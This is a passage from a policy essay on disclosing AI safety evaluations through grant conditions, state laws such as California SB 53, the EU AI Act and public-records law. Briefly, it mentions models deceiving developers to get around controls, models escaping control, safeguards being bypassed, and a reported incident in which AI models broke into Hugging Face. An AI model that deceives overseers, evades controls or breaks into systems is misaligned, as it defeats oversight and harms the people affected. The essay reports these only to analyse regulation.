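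The government already asks for commitments that go beyond the funded work. According to Hunton's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* (2026), some certifications in current research grants, on subjects such as discrimination and foreign influence, require a university to assess the whole institution. These mostly concern how the recipient behaves rather than what it must publish.

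Compute awards give a funder the most room to require disclosure. If Company A trains a model on public computers, the model is the product of the award, and every safety evaluation of it is information about what the public paid for. A condition requiring disclosure of those evaluations would be closely connected to the project even if the company paid for them itself.

### Asking for results with safeguards on and off

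A funder also has to decide which results to ask for. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer should test each model twice, once in a version that does not refuse requests, to measure what the model can do, and once with its safeguards in place, to measure what an ordinary user could get from it.

Either result can mislead if readers see it alone. Suppose that Company A's model, with its safeguards on, helps a novice with none of the nine stages of making a pathogen. If the version without safeguards helps with two stages, the public is relying on the safeguards, and someone who bypasses them or steals the model gets the help. If neither version helps, the model is probably harmless whether or not the safeguards work.

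Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' reports and found that companies rarely published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, while Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without defining the term. Meta had published one vague sentence about chemical, biological and similar risks for Llama 3.1. Those models are now old, so the paper can't show what companies do today, but it shows how much their reporting varied when nobody set a standard.

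A contract would need to define the version without safeguards carefully. As Bowen and colleagues point out, many developers train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so there may be no earlier version to test, and the company would have to build one. A clause could require the company to report how often that version still refused, because refusals would leave some of the model's capabilities unmeasured.

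Some of the most important uses of a model may never involve the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that a company uses for its own sensitive work, such as writing training code or running safety tests. It proposes that developers disclose what these models can do, how the company uses them, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. The public would get a short or redacted summary, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the details. For example, a company would report how long a model works without human direction and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

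### A sample clause for Company A

The following terms could go into Company A's grant or compute award. They use the four levels of public disclosure described earlier, and a funder would pick one. Each version relies on the same definitions:

> A "covered model" is any model that the Recipient trains or tests with support from this award. A "safety evaluation" is any test, whoever pays for it, of whether a covered model can help cause serious harm of a kind listed in the award.

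The words "whoever pays for it" prevent the company from avoiding disclosure by paying for a worrying test from its private budget. The list of harms limits the condition to risks related to the funded work. It would include only biological weapons for the biology grant, and could also include cyberattacks for the compute award.

At the lowest level, the public learns nothing and the funder learns the results:

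> Within 30 days after each safety evaluation, the Recipient will give the Agency the results with safeguards on and with safeguards off. The Agency will keep the evaluation confidential unless the law requires its release.

The last words are necessary because an agency cannot promise to ignore FOIA, which would apply to its copy of the results.

The next version produces a bare notice:

> Within 30 days after each safety evaluation, the Recipient will publish a notice giving the name of the covered model, the type of harm tested and the test dates. The notice will state that it does not show the model is safe.

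A reader would learn that Company A tested a model for biological risk in March, but not what the test found. The required warning addresses the danger that people will assume the result was good just because a test took place.

A clause for a summary report would ask for much more:

> Before it releases a covered model, and within 90 days after it first uses the model for its own research and development, the Recipient will publish a summary. The summary will include the scope of each safety evaluation, the results with safeguards on and off, the score the Recipient had chosen in advance as dangerous, and the main limitations. If the Recipient uses the model in its own research, the summary will also include the tasks the model is used for, how long it works without human direction, and the share of the model's changes to training systems that a human expert reviews.

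Under this version, the public would learn that the model helped with two of nine stages when safeguards were off and none when they were on, and that the company had set its limit at three. The deadline for internal use matters because a company can rely on a powerful model for months before selling it.

The fourth version requires a detailed report:

> Every three months, the Recipient will publish a report that includes its test methods, the number of attempts, how often the version without safeguards still refused, the evidence for each finding, and any questions it could not answer. The Recipient may remove trade secrets and details that would help someone cause serious harm. It will mark and explain each removal, and it will not remove a finding for being unfavourable. It will give the Agency the full report.

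Readers could then judge whether the testers had tried hard enough. If the testers had made only five attempts at each stage, a result of two out of nine might be too low.

The summary version is probably the best choice for a $15 million grant. It gives the public the conclusions and takes less work than a quarterly report. The detailed version makes more sense for a large compute award, where the public helped create the model. The internal-use terms also belong in the compute award, since a biology grant has little to do with how Company A's engineers write code.

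Outsiders would still have trouble enforcing any of these clauses. A funding condition is a promise to the funder, so a journalist usually can't sue Company A for breaking it, and officials can waive it or fail to check. The summary and detailed clauses should therefore also require the company to send the agency a copy of everything it publishes and to certify compliance each year, and the agency should make both requirements material to payment. The copy would be an agency record, and a false certification could expose the company to a claim under the False Claims Act.

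### Whether developers would turn the money down

The record of the GSA clause suggests that companies will complain and try to change the terms before refusing the money. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised the June 2026 draft, objecting to its treatment of open-source AI and its wording about bias, among other things (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

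The GSA made several concessions. After complaints about an earlier version, the June draft added protection for trade secrets to its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version dropped most of the language on bias but kept the government's right to test models. It took effect only in October, so there has been little time to see whether any company will stop selling to the government because of it.

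Semiconductor subsidies are a rough comparison. In 2023 the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, said it could not accept some of the conditions on US factory grants, which included sharing unexpected profits with the government. TSMC later took a grant of up to $6.6 billion. A $15 million research grant, however, gives a company far less reason to accept conditions it dislikes.

Company A can easily do without its grant, and will give it up if it expects publishing its biology results to cost more than $15 million a year in lost customers or legal trouble. It would be much more reluctant to give up the contract. The start-up whose free computing time was worth more than its cash income would accept almost any condition. Funding conditions therefore have the most influence over small developers, whose models are usually less capable, and the least over the companies whose evaluations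 people most want to read.

If Company A refused the disclosure terms, the public's loss would depend on whether the company would run the biology tests without the grant. If it would, the funder can give the $15 million to researchers who are willing to publish. If it would not, a refusal would mean less testing. A funder could find out by asking how much testing the company did before the grant.

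Refusals could also distort what the public sees, because companies that expect bad evaluation results have more reason to turn down funding that requires disclosure. Published evaluations would then make the industry look safer than it is. Funding conditions cannot fix this because they bind only the companies that take the money.

The Energy Department's arrangement for its supercomputers is a sensible way to reduce the problem. A funder could offer Company A the $40 million of computing time free if it agrees to publish a summary of its safety evaluations, and at full price if it does not. If the company declined to publish, it could still use the machines, but taxpayers would not subsidise its secrecy. It might not be willing to pay $40 million to hide results that are merely embarrassing. But it should have to report dangerous results to the government in either case, because a developer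 with $2 billion a year could afford the full price.

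## Laws that require publication whether or not a company is funded

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their safety evaluations, whether or not they take public money. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules.

### Who the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets two thresholds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting companies under common control. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses.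 Only large frontier developers must publish anything about their safety evaluations.

An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers use for training, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million GPU-hours and cost $140 million to $280 million at rental prices of $2 to $4 an hour.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. An earlier version defined large developers by computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but lawmakers replaced that definition with the revenue test. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, copies both thresholds. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues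 (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can add models below that level. The Act has no revenue test. The duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them.

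The American laws require less disclosure where they take public support into account. New York exempts academic research at its universities and Empire AI, a state-funded consortium that runs a shared supercomputer. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a secrecy clause in such a contract could override the duty to publish.

### What the public sees and what only officials see

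SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, what results they would treat as dangerous and how they would respond. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

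This is a summary report on the four-level scale of public reporting. The developer does not have to publish transcripts, test designs or results both with and without safeguards. It writes its own framework and has to summarise only the assessments it carries out under that framework, so worrying results from a test that staff ran for another purpose could stay private. Leaving them out would carry some legal risk, though, because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

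Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of the risks of using their own models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

New York and Illinois follow the same pattern but shorten the incident deadline to 72 hours. New York's final text also lets a new state office consider further publication requirements, so the law could become stronger without another vote.

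The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires an audit. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary. The auditor checks whether the company followed the act and its own framework, not whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

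The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but the results go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The commitment to publish comes from a voluntary code of practice that the Commission received in July 2025. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a full report on each model and publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which leaves them some discretion. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance in other ways.

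| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold for safety duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations |
| Public receives | Framework and summary of results | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of results, from developers that sign the code |
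| Only officials receive | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Same as California | Same as California | Incident reports and full evaluation documents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Redactions

All three states let developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

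These grounds for redaction are narrower than FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. A company cannot remove a result just because it has always kept such results private. The public-safety ground also deals with the problem in *Milner*, since a developer can remove steps for making a pathogen without anyone having to classify them.

The main weakness of the state laws is that the company decides what to remove and a reader cannot challenge its decision. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing or improperly redacted report, whereas someone whose FOIA request fails can sue, and a judge can look at the withheld pages.

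### Filings that records requests cannot reach

A state's public-records law normally lets the public request reports that companies send to state offices. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and reports from employees who raise concerns. The public therefore has no right to read them, and a requester cannot argue that release would be harmless or in the public interest.

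The California constitution requires legislators to justify a law that limits access to public records. They wrote that these reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report on an ongoing cyberattack. But the exemption has no end date, so it also covers a summary of the risks of a model that the company stopped using three years ago, for which the reason is much weaker.

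In Illinois, the developer sends even state officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and the report is still redacted if they ask to see it. The act also exempts from public disclosure any unredacted copy or auditor's notes that the state does receive.

The state exemptions may not protect an incident report once state officials share it. All three laws let them pass reports to other authorities, which can include federal agencies. A federal agency's copy would probably be an agency record under FOIA. Exemption 3 covers only federal statutes, so the agency could not rely on a state statute and would probably invoke exemption 4 instead.

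New York's exemption may also have a gap. In the New York State Senate's copy of the amending bill, the exemption covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't cover these reports, though a court would probably treat the mismatch as a drafting mistake.

New York and Illinois require large developers to register with the state, and privately held ones must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Neither law exempts these filings from public records requests. If a public fund acquired 5% of a leading AI company, a records request might at least confirm the stake.

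The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of what developers submit, but does not expressly exempt those documents from the EU's general law on access to documents. Under that law, the Commission can refuse to release a document if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report on a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy over the manufacturer's objections, whereas Seife lost his American case about a drug for the same disease. A company's evaluation may contain more dangerous material than a drug trial, and the Commission can refuse a request on public-security grounds without weighing the public interest in disclosure.

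### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). When Mondaq published *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, the state's emergency office was taking reports through contact details on its website because it had not yet released its official reporting system.

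The most detailed work on SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It is meant to guide the officials who put such laws into practice, not to measure how well companies have complied. It explains the reasoning behind each part of the law and the trade-offs in implementing it, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It concludes that the law is a critical first step, but that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

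Several of the writers have a stake in the subject. Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the 2025 California report that recommended this approach. Another now works at the state office that receives the filings, and a third is at Anthropic. They know the law well, but their judgement that it is a good start is not independent evidence that it is working.

The wording of SB 53 seems to justify their concern about incidents. A critical safety incident generally requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Unless the models' behaviour fell under that exception, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report one of the year's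 most serious AI incidents.

No penalty under SB 53 or state lawsuit to enforce it appears to have become public by early December 2026. Companies may be complying, or the attorney general may not be looking closely. The emergency office must produce its first yearly report on incidents from January 2027, but the report will combine and anonymise them, so it will not show which companies reported.

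### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, and it protects companies too. A developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish a judgement about catastrophic risk forces it to express a contested opinion about its own product.

Whether a disclosure law survives a First Amendment challenge depends mainly on which legal test the court applies. In a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government can require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception. Courts have since applied this lenient test to some other disclosures. Laws that don't qualify for it must pass a stricter test, and many fail.

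Two decisions from 2024 show the risk that courts could block California's disclosure laws. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the state, blocked a requirement that online companies report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. A few weeks later it ruled for X, the social media company, against a law requiring platforms to report how they define and moderate hate speech and extremism. In both cases, the judges thought the state was demanding opinions on controversial subjects.

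SB 53 is easier to defend because whether a model helped a novice with two stages of making a pathogen is a question of fact, even if people disagree about what the result means. Developers also choose their own danger thresholds, so they do not have to adopt the state's view of acceptable risk. The objection would be stronger against a law that made companies describe their models as dangerous.

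Courts have not yet settled whether disclosure laws for AI developers are constitutional. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a separate California law that requires developers to disclose what data they use to train their models. A federal judge refused to block the law, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeal is only about whether to block the law temporarily, so even a win for California would not decide whether it is constitutional.

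In April 2026 xAI also sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law's disclosure demands were compelled speech and that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. No court appears to have decided a free-speech challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

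### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's administration wants a single, lighter national standard. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that these laws are unconstitutional, interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal rules, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws and said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

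An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remains in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts over the past year to override state AI laws has been a statute.

The more likely threat to the state laws is a federal bill that replaces them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would also have required large developers to publish the risks they assessed before each release, along with the results, and to undergo an audit every six months. The draft would therefore have replaced the states' publication requirements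 with a federal one that Congress could let expire.

Supporters of a national standard say that companies cannot easily follow 50 different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, a technology industry representative, argues in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that the cost falls most heavily on smaller businesses. That is a weak argument against these particular laws, since they exempt small companies from most duties and the three states use nearly identical definitions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

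The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would leave states free to decide what they buy, so a state could still make safety evaluations a term of its own contracts.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. President Trump could veto the revised bill, and Democrats have too few seats to override a veto alone.

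### Company A under the statutes

Company A's income of $2 billion is well above the revenue threshold. If it trained its newest model with more than 10²⁶ operations, California requires it to publish its framework and, when it releases the model, a summary of its biology results. The summary must cover any test the company carried out under its framework, whether the grant or the company's own $3 million paid for it.

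SB 53 requires a summary of results but does not specify how detailed it must be. The summary might give as much detail as the sample clause for a summary report would require, or it might say only that the model was "below the threshold for biological risk", which might be enough to comply.

Company A does not have to publish a report when it gives the unreleased model to the government's institute under the testing agreement, because this does not count as releasing it. It does have to publish one when it supplies the model to a government agency under the $100 million contract. If Company A first used the model in its own research for six months, the emergency office would normally receive two confidential summaries in that time, and the public would receive nothing.

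A fine of $1 million is 0.05% of Company A's yearly income, which is small compared with what it might lose if publishing a bad result drove customers away. The European maximum would be about $60 million. For a company this size, bad publicity from a lawsuit may be a bigger deterrent than the American fines.

### The publicly funded start-up

The start-up with $30 million in income and $40 million in free computing time can avoid all of the American duties. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, its award covers 10 million to 20 million GPU-hours. Training one model with all of them would use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, at most about 30% of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Even if the company reached that threshold, its revenue would be far below $500 million, so it would have to publish only the basic facts about its model. It would not face SB 53's fines, which apply only to large developers.

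European law might cover the start-up. A single training run of that size exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so if the start-up sold the model in the EU, it would have to evaluate the model and report to the AI Office. If it divided the computing time equally among three models, each would fall below the threshold.

California's legislators left small developers out to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, though they acknowledged that such companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further laws. This approach makes sense if danger rises with computing power and revenue, but it fits specialised models poorly. The American laws cover only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, so a model trained only on genetic data might be useful for designing pathogens and still fall outside them at any size. Companies that build such scientific models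 are more typical recipients of public research money than large developers are.

A funding condition could close part of this gap, and SB 53 could provide one through CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that the state will develop only if legislators fund it. A 14-member group would recommend who may use the cluster and on what terms. The act does not require users to publish safety evaluations, but the group could recommend that requirement.

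## How far the comparison with public-records law holds

California's legislators made the duty to publish depend on a developer's size and computing power, regardless of whether it receives public money. Many people would find that odd, since residents who can see what their town pays to repair a road may also expect to see what a state-funded laboratory produces. Three arguments could support this expectation: the public is entitled to see what it paid for, anyone who does the government's work owes the public the same openness as the government, and the public is entitled to know about the risks it bears. Only the first depends directly on funding.

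### The payment argument

The argument has two premises:

- Public money paid for the safety evaluation.
- Whoever pays for a piece of work is entitled to see it.

Some specialists in records law take a similar view. The Global Right to Information Rating gives countries' laws points for covering private bodies that perform a public function or receive significant public funding. The United States got no points on either count and ranked 69th in 2018 (Aman and Rookard, 2019, *Private Government and the Transparency Deficit*).

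Whether public money paid for an evaluation depends on what the money was for. Company A's grant pays for most of its biology tests. Its $100 million contract pays for a product, not for evaluations, just as a hospital that buys a scanner does not also buy the manufacturer's engineering notes. The grant also lets Company A spend more of its own money on testing its models' hacking skills, but a tax cut frees up a company's money in the same way. If such indirect support counted as public funding for the tests, almost every business in the country would have to disclose its files.

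The claim that the public is entitled to see work it pays for faces a different objection. Officials agree the terms of funding on the public's behalf. If those terms let the recipient keep the data, as they did for the diabetes researchers in *Forsham*, the public has arguably received what it paid for. Officials may even have got more for the money by letting the recipient keep its secrets.

Supporters can answer that officials sometimes make bad bargains, and that voters can't judge a bargain without knowing what it produced. This is a good answer, but it justifies only as much disclosure as voters need to judge the spending. For Company A's grant, that would probably include the accounts, the test designs and the results, but not obviously transcripts with instructions for making a pathogen.

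Texas has written a limited version of the payment argument into its public-records law. The statute's definition of public information, which Boyd quoted in his dissent in the Houston case, includes information that someone produces "for a governmental body" in connection with official business, if that body spends public money to have it produced. So if a Texas agency paid Company A to evaluate a model that the agency planned to buy, the public could request the results even if only Company A had them. The biology file is probably outside the definition, because Company A ran those tests for itself and the state only helped pay for them.

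Bommasani and colleagues write that a government that buys AI needs information about a model to use it responsibly. But officials can read a model's evaluations before they sign a contract without publishing them, so this need supports disclosure to the buyer more than disclosure to the public.

Military spending is the hardest case for the payment argument, because the public pays for all of it and sees little of the work. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes a research laboratory that paid more than $100,000 to a company supplying generative AI to the Defense Department. In response to a FOIA request, the laboratory sent pages of blacked-out text and would not explain the purpose of the research. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, warns that the AI systems armed forces and spy agencies use are the most likely to cause irreversible damage,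 yet the least likely to leave records the public can read.

Someone who accepts the payment argument can still defend some of this secrecy, because a good reason can outweigh a right without abolishing it. For example, a landlord's right to enter a flat gives way to the tenant's privacy. On this view, public funding creates a presumption in favour of disclosure, and officials must give a reason for every exception.

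Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* argues that public ownership should widen accountability, but warns that companies could treat a small state stake as political insurance. The warning is reasonable, because a small shareholding gives a government no special access to a company's files unless it negotiates for that access when it buys the shares. Without such an agreement, a government that owns a small part of a developer may have no better claim to its records than one that is only a customer.

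### Identical models, different funding

Suppose two developers train the same model, one on free public computers and the other on computers rented with its investors' money. Each finds that the model helps a novice with two of the nine stages of making a pathogen. Under the payment argument, the public has a right to read the first developer's evaluation but not the second's.

If two AI models pose the same danger and only one was developed with public funds, anyone who thinks the public should see the safety evaluations of both must have a reason other than the funding. Public funding does give taxpayers an interest in whether the computing time it paid for was a sensible use of public money, who else applied for that time and what the government got in return. But these questions are mostly about the funder's decisions, and the public could answer many of them from the funder's own records.

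Taxpayers may have helped create the danger from the publicly funded model, which might not exist without the free computing time. This distinguishes the two companies, but it makes the government responsible as well as the developer. Officials therefore have good reason to require safety tests and a published summary before they award the computing time.

A grant for something unrelated to safety makes the limits of payment as a reason for disclosure clearer. Suppose a state gives Company A $200,000 to translate court forms into Vietnamese, and the company has found, using its own money, that its newest model can break into poorly protected computer networks. Taxpayers can reasonably ask to see the translations and how many mistakes they contain, but they did not pay for the hacking tests.

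A state could still require every grant recipient to publish all of its safety evaluations. The public would then learn about the hacking results, but only because Company A happened to receive a translation grant. A competitor with an equally dangerous model and no such grant would not have to publish anything. Company A could also avoid the rule by returning the $200,000, which is far less than the $15 million it might already be willing to give up.

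### The delegation argument

This argument replaces payment with the kind of work a company does:

- Testing AI models for dangerous abilities is government work.
- Government work should stay open to the public when a private body does it.

Aman and Rookard argue that public power remains public when private parties exercise it, and that the right to see a document should depend on its subject, not on who wrote it or where it is. The Ohio judges in *Oriana House* took the opposite view. They accepted that a nonprofit did government work by holding offenders, but still let it keep its files closed.

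Judges and scholars don't agree on what counts as government work. Aman and Rookard partly avoid the problem by considering how much authority a contract gives the contractor. A company that maintains a city swimming pool gets almost none, while one that provides health care in a private prison makes decisions that can seriously harm people. Aman and Rookard would demand more openness from contractors that use their own discretion, deal directly with the public or affect vulnerable people.

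By this standard, Company A's biology tests are private work, because no official handed them to the company and it tests its own models for its own reasons. Aman and Rookard would consider whether a record came from an agreement with the government or from purely private dealings. The grant is such an agreement, which complicates the question slightly, but it pays the company to continue its own work and gives it no authority over anyone else.

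Some writers would treat large AI companies as partly public regardless of any agreement with the government. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that the public should help write the principles that private developers' models follow, because those developers increasingly shape how people communicate and get information. It would extend constitutional ideas beyond the "state action" cases such as *Rendell-Baker*, which mostly limit constitutional duties to government.

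Influence is different from delegated authority. Newspapers greatly influence public debate, but few people think this gives readers a right to see reporters' notes. Influence also has little to do with funding. If a company's power over public life justifies public oversight, it does so whether or not the company has a grant, and legislators would need to write a rule for powerful companies in general.

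In the extreme case, a government could decide that a leading AI company was too important to stay in private hands. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers this possibility for both the United States and China. A nationalised American laboratory would probably have to answer FOIA requests, but it is doubtful that the public would learn more, because a government that took over a laboratory for security reasons would probably classify much of its work.

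The delegation argument fits private testers and auditors better than it fits developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that choose to take part, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. Certification would affect other people's legal rights, because someone harmed by a certified model might be unable to sue. The public would therefore have a good claim to see how the certifier reached its decision, even if developers paid all the certifier's costs.

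### How outsourcing can hide public work

The best evidence for the delegation argument comes from ordinary government contracting. Aman and Rookard cite an estimate that US federal spending on contractors grew from about $300 billion in 2003–04 to about $500 billion in 2012, and that contractors' staff outnumbered federal employees by two to one. If a prison moves from public to private management, the public may lose the right to request most of its records even if the prisoners and guards stay.

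Bunker and Davis (1998), in *Privatized Government Functions and Freedom of Information*, found that neither FOIA nor most state records laws explicitly gave access to the files of private bodies that perform public functions. Feiser (1999), in *Privatization and the Freedom of Information Act*, proposed that courts consider a body's public function or the nature of the information rather than where the records are kept. Most judges have not gone that far. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press counted only ten states in which courts had ruled on when privately created documents become public.

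A few states have addressed records held by contractors. Hammitt, in a paper for the National Freedom of Information Coalition, describes Connecticut as one of the few places to legislate specifically for them. Rhode Island's highest court has quoted the state's legislators, who wanted to make sure that hiring private contractors did not hinder access to public information. The Tennessee judges in *Memphis Publishing* had the same concern when they opened the child-care nonprofit's files.

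Businesses can fairly object that records requests are expensive and may help their competitors. Aman and Rookard respond by proposing that contracts make the agency the default owner of any information a contractor creates for it. An agency that wanted the contractor to own the information would have to justify that choice in advance, and a court could review its reasons. Anyone could then send FOIA requests to the agency, which would handle them and claim any exemptions, so the contractor would not need its own records office.

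The Private Prison Information Act, a bill that Senator Benjamin Cardin introduced, is a narrower model. It would treat the records of private prisons that hold federal prisoners as federal agency records, and would make compliance a material term of the contract. A bill about one industry is easier to pass and test, but it does not affect other industries.

If the federal testing institute hired Company A to test other developers' models, the ownership rule would make the transcripts government property from the start, so nobody would have to prove that officials had supervised the work closely enough for them to count as agency records. The rule would not open Company A's tests of its own models to disclosure, and a research grant may not count as the kind of contract Aman and Rookard have in mind.

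### When officials rely on a company's tests

Export officials might read a developer's safety evaluation, decide that its model is harmless and let the company sell it abroad. Even if the developer takes no grants, contracts or free computing time and has only tested its own product, the public has a strong reason to see the evaluation, because nobody outside the government can otherwise judge whether officials made a good decision.

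Judge David Bazelon dissented when the federal appeals court ruled against the doctors in the diabetes case, two years before the Supreme Court did. Kelleher (1978), in *Applying the Freedom of Information Act*, explains that Bazelon considered three facts together: the government had funded the study, had a right to see the data and had relied on the results. The other judges feared a "chilling effect" if outsiders could demand researchers' files. Bazelon thought requiring reliance would reduce this problem, since officials would usually rely on a study only after the researchers had finished and published it.

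The developer with no public funding might not have met Bazelon's test. But if the aim is to check a government decision, whether officials relied on a study seems more important than whether they funded it. Officials fund many studies that never influence a decision, while an evaluation that leads them to approve a model can affect everyone the model might harm.

Government decisions about AI can depend on evidence the public has not seen. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that led to the worldwide suspension of two of the company's models within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The department used an export-control power it had never before applied to AI model access, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. If officials relied on Anthropic's own evaluations when they imposed or lifted the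 controls, outsiders would need those evaluations to judge the decisions.

The developer can object that it doesn't control which documents officials rely on. It would be unfair for a company's whole archive to become public because an official cited one of its reports. A better rule would require officials to publish the evidence behind a binding decision, with the dangerous parts removed. The developer's other files would stay private.

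### The hazard argument

The argument from risk has three premises:

- A company's models expose the public to serious danger.
- People are entitled to know about serious dangers that others impose on them.
- Safety evaluations provide that knowledge.

American environmental law already requires some companies to disclose information whether or not they have ever received a government grant. *Information Access* (Vladeck, 2009) surveys FOIA and other federal right-to-know laws, and some of the others apply directly to companies. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Act requires larger factories in many industries to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures.

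Nobody can be sure which AI models are dangerous until someone has tested them, so a disclosure rule that covered only dangerous models would depend on the results it was supposed to reveal. State legislators have dealt with this by using computing power and revenue as rough proxies for danger.

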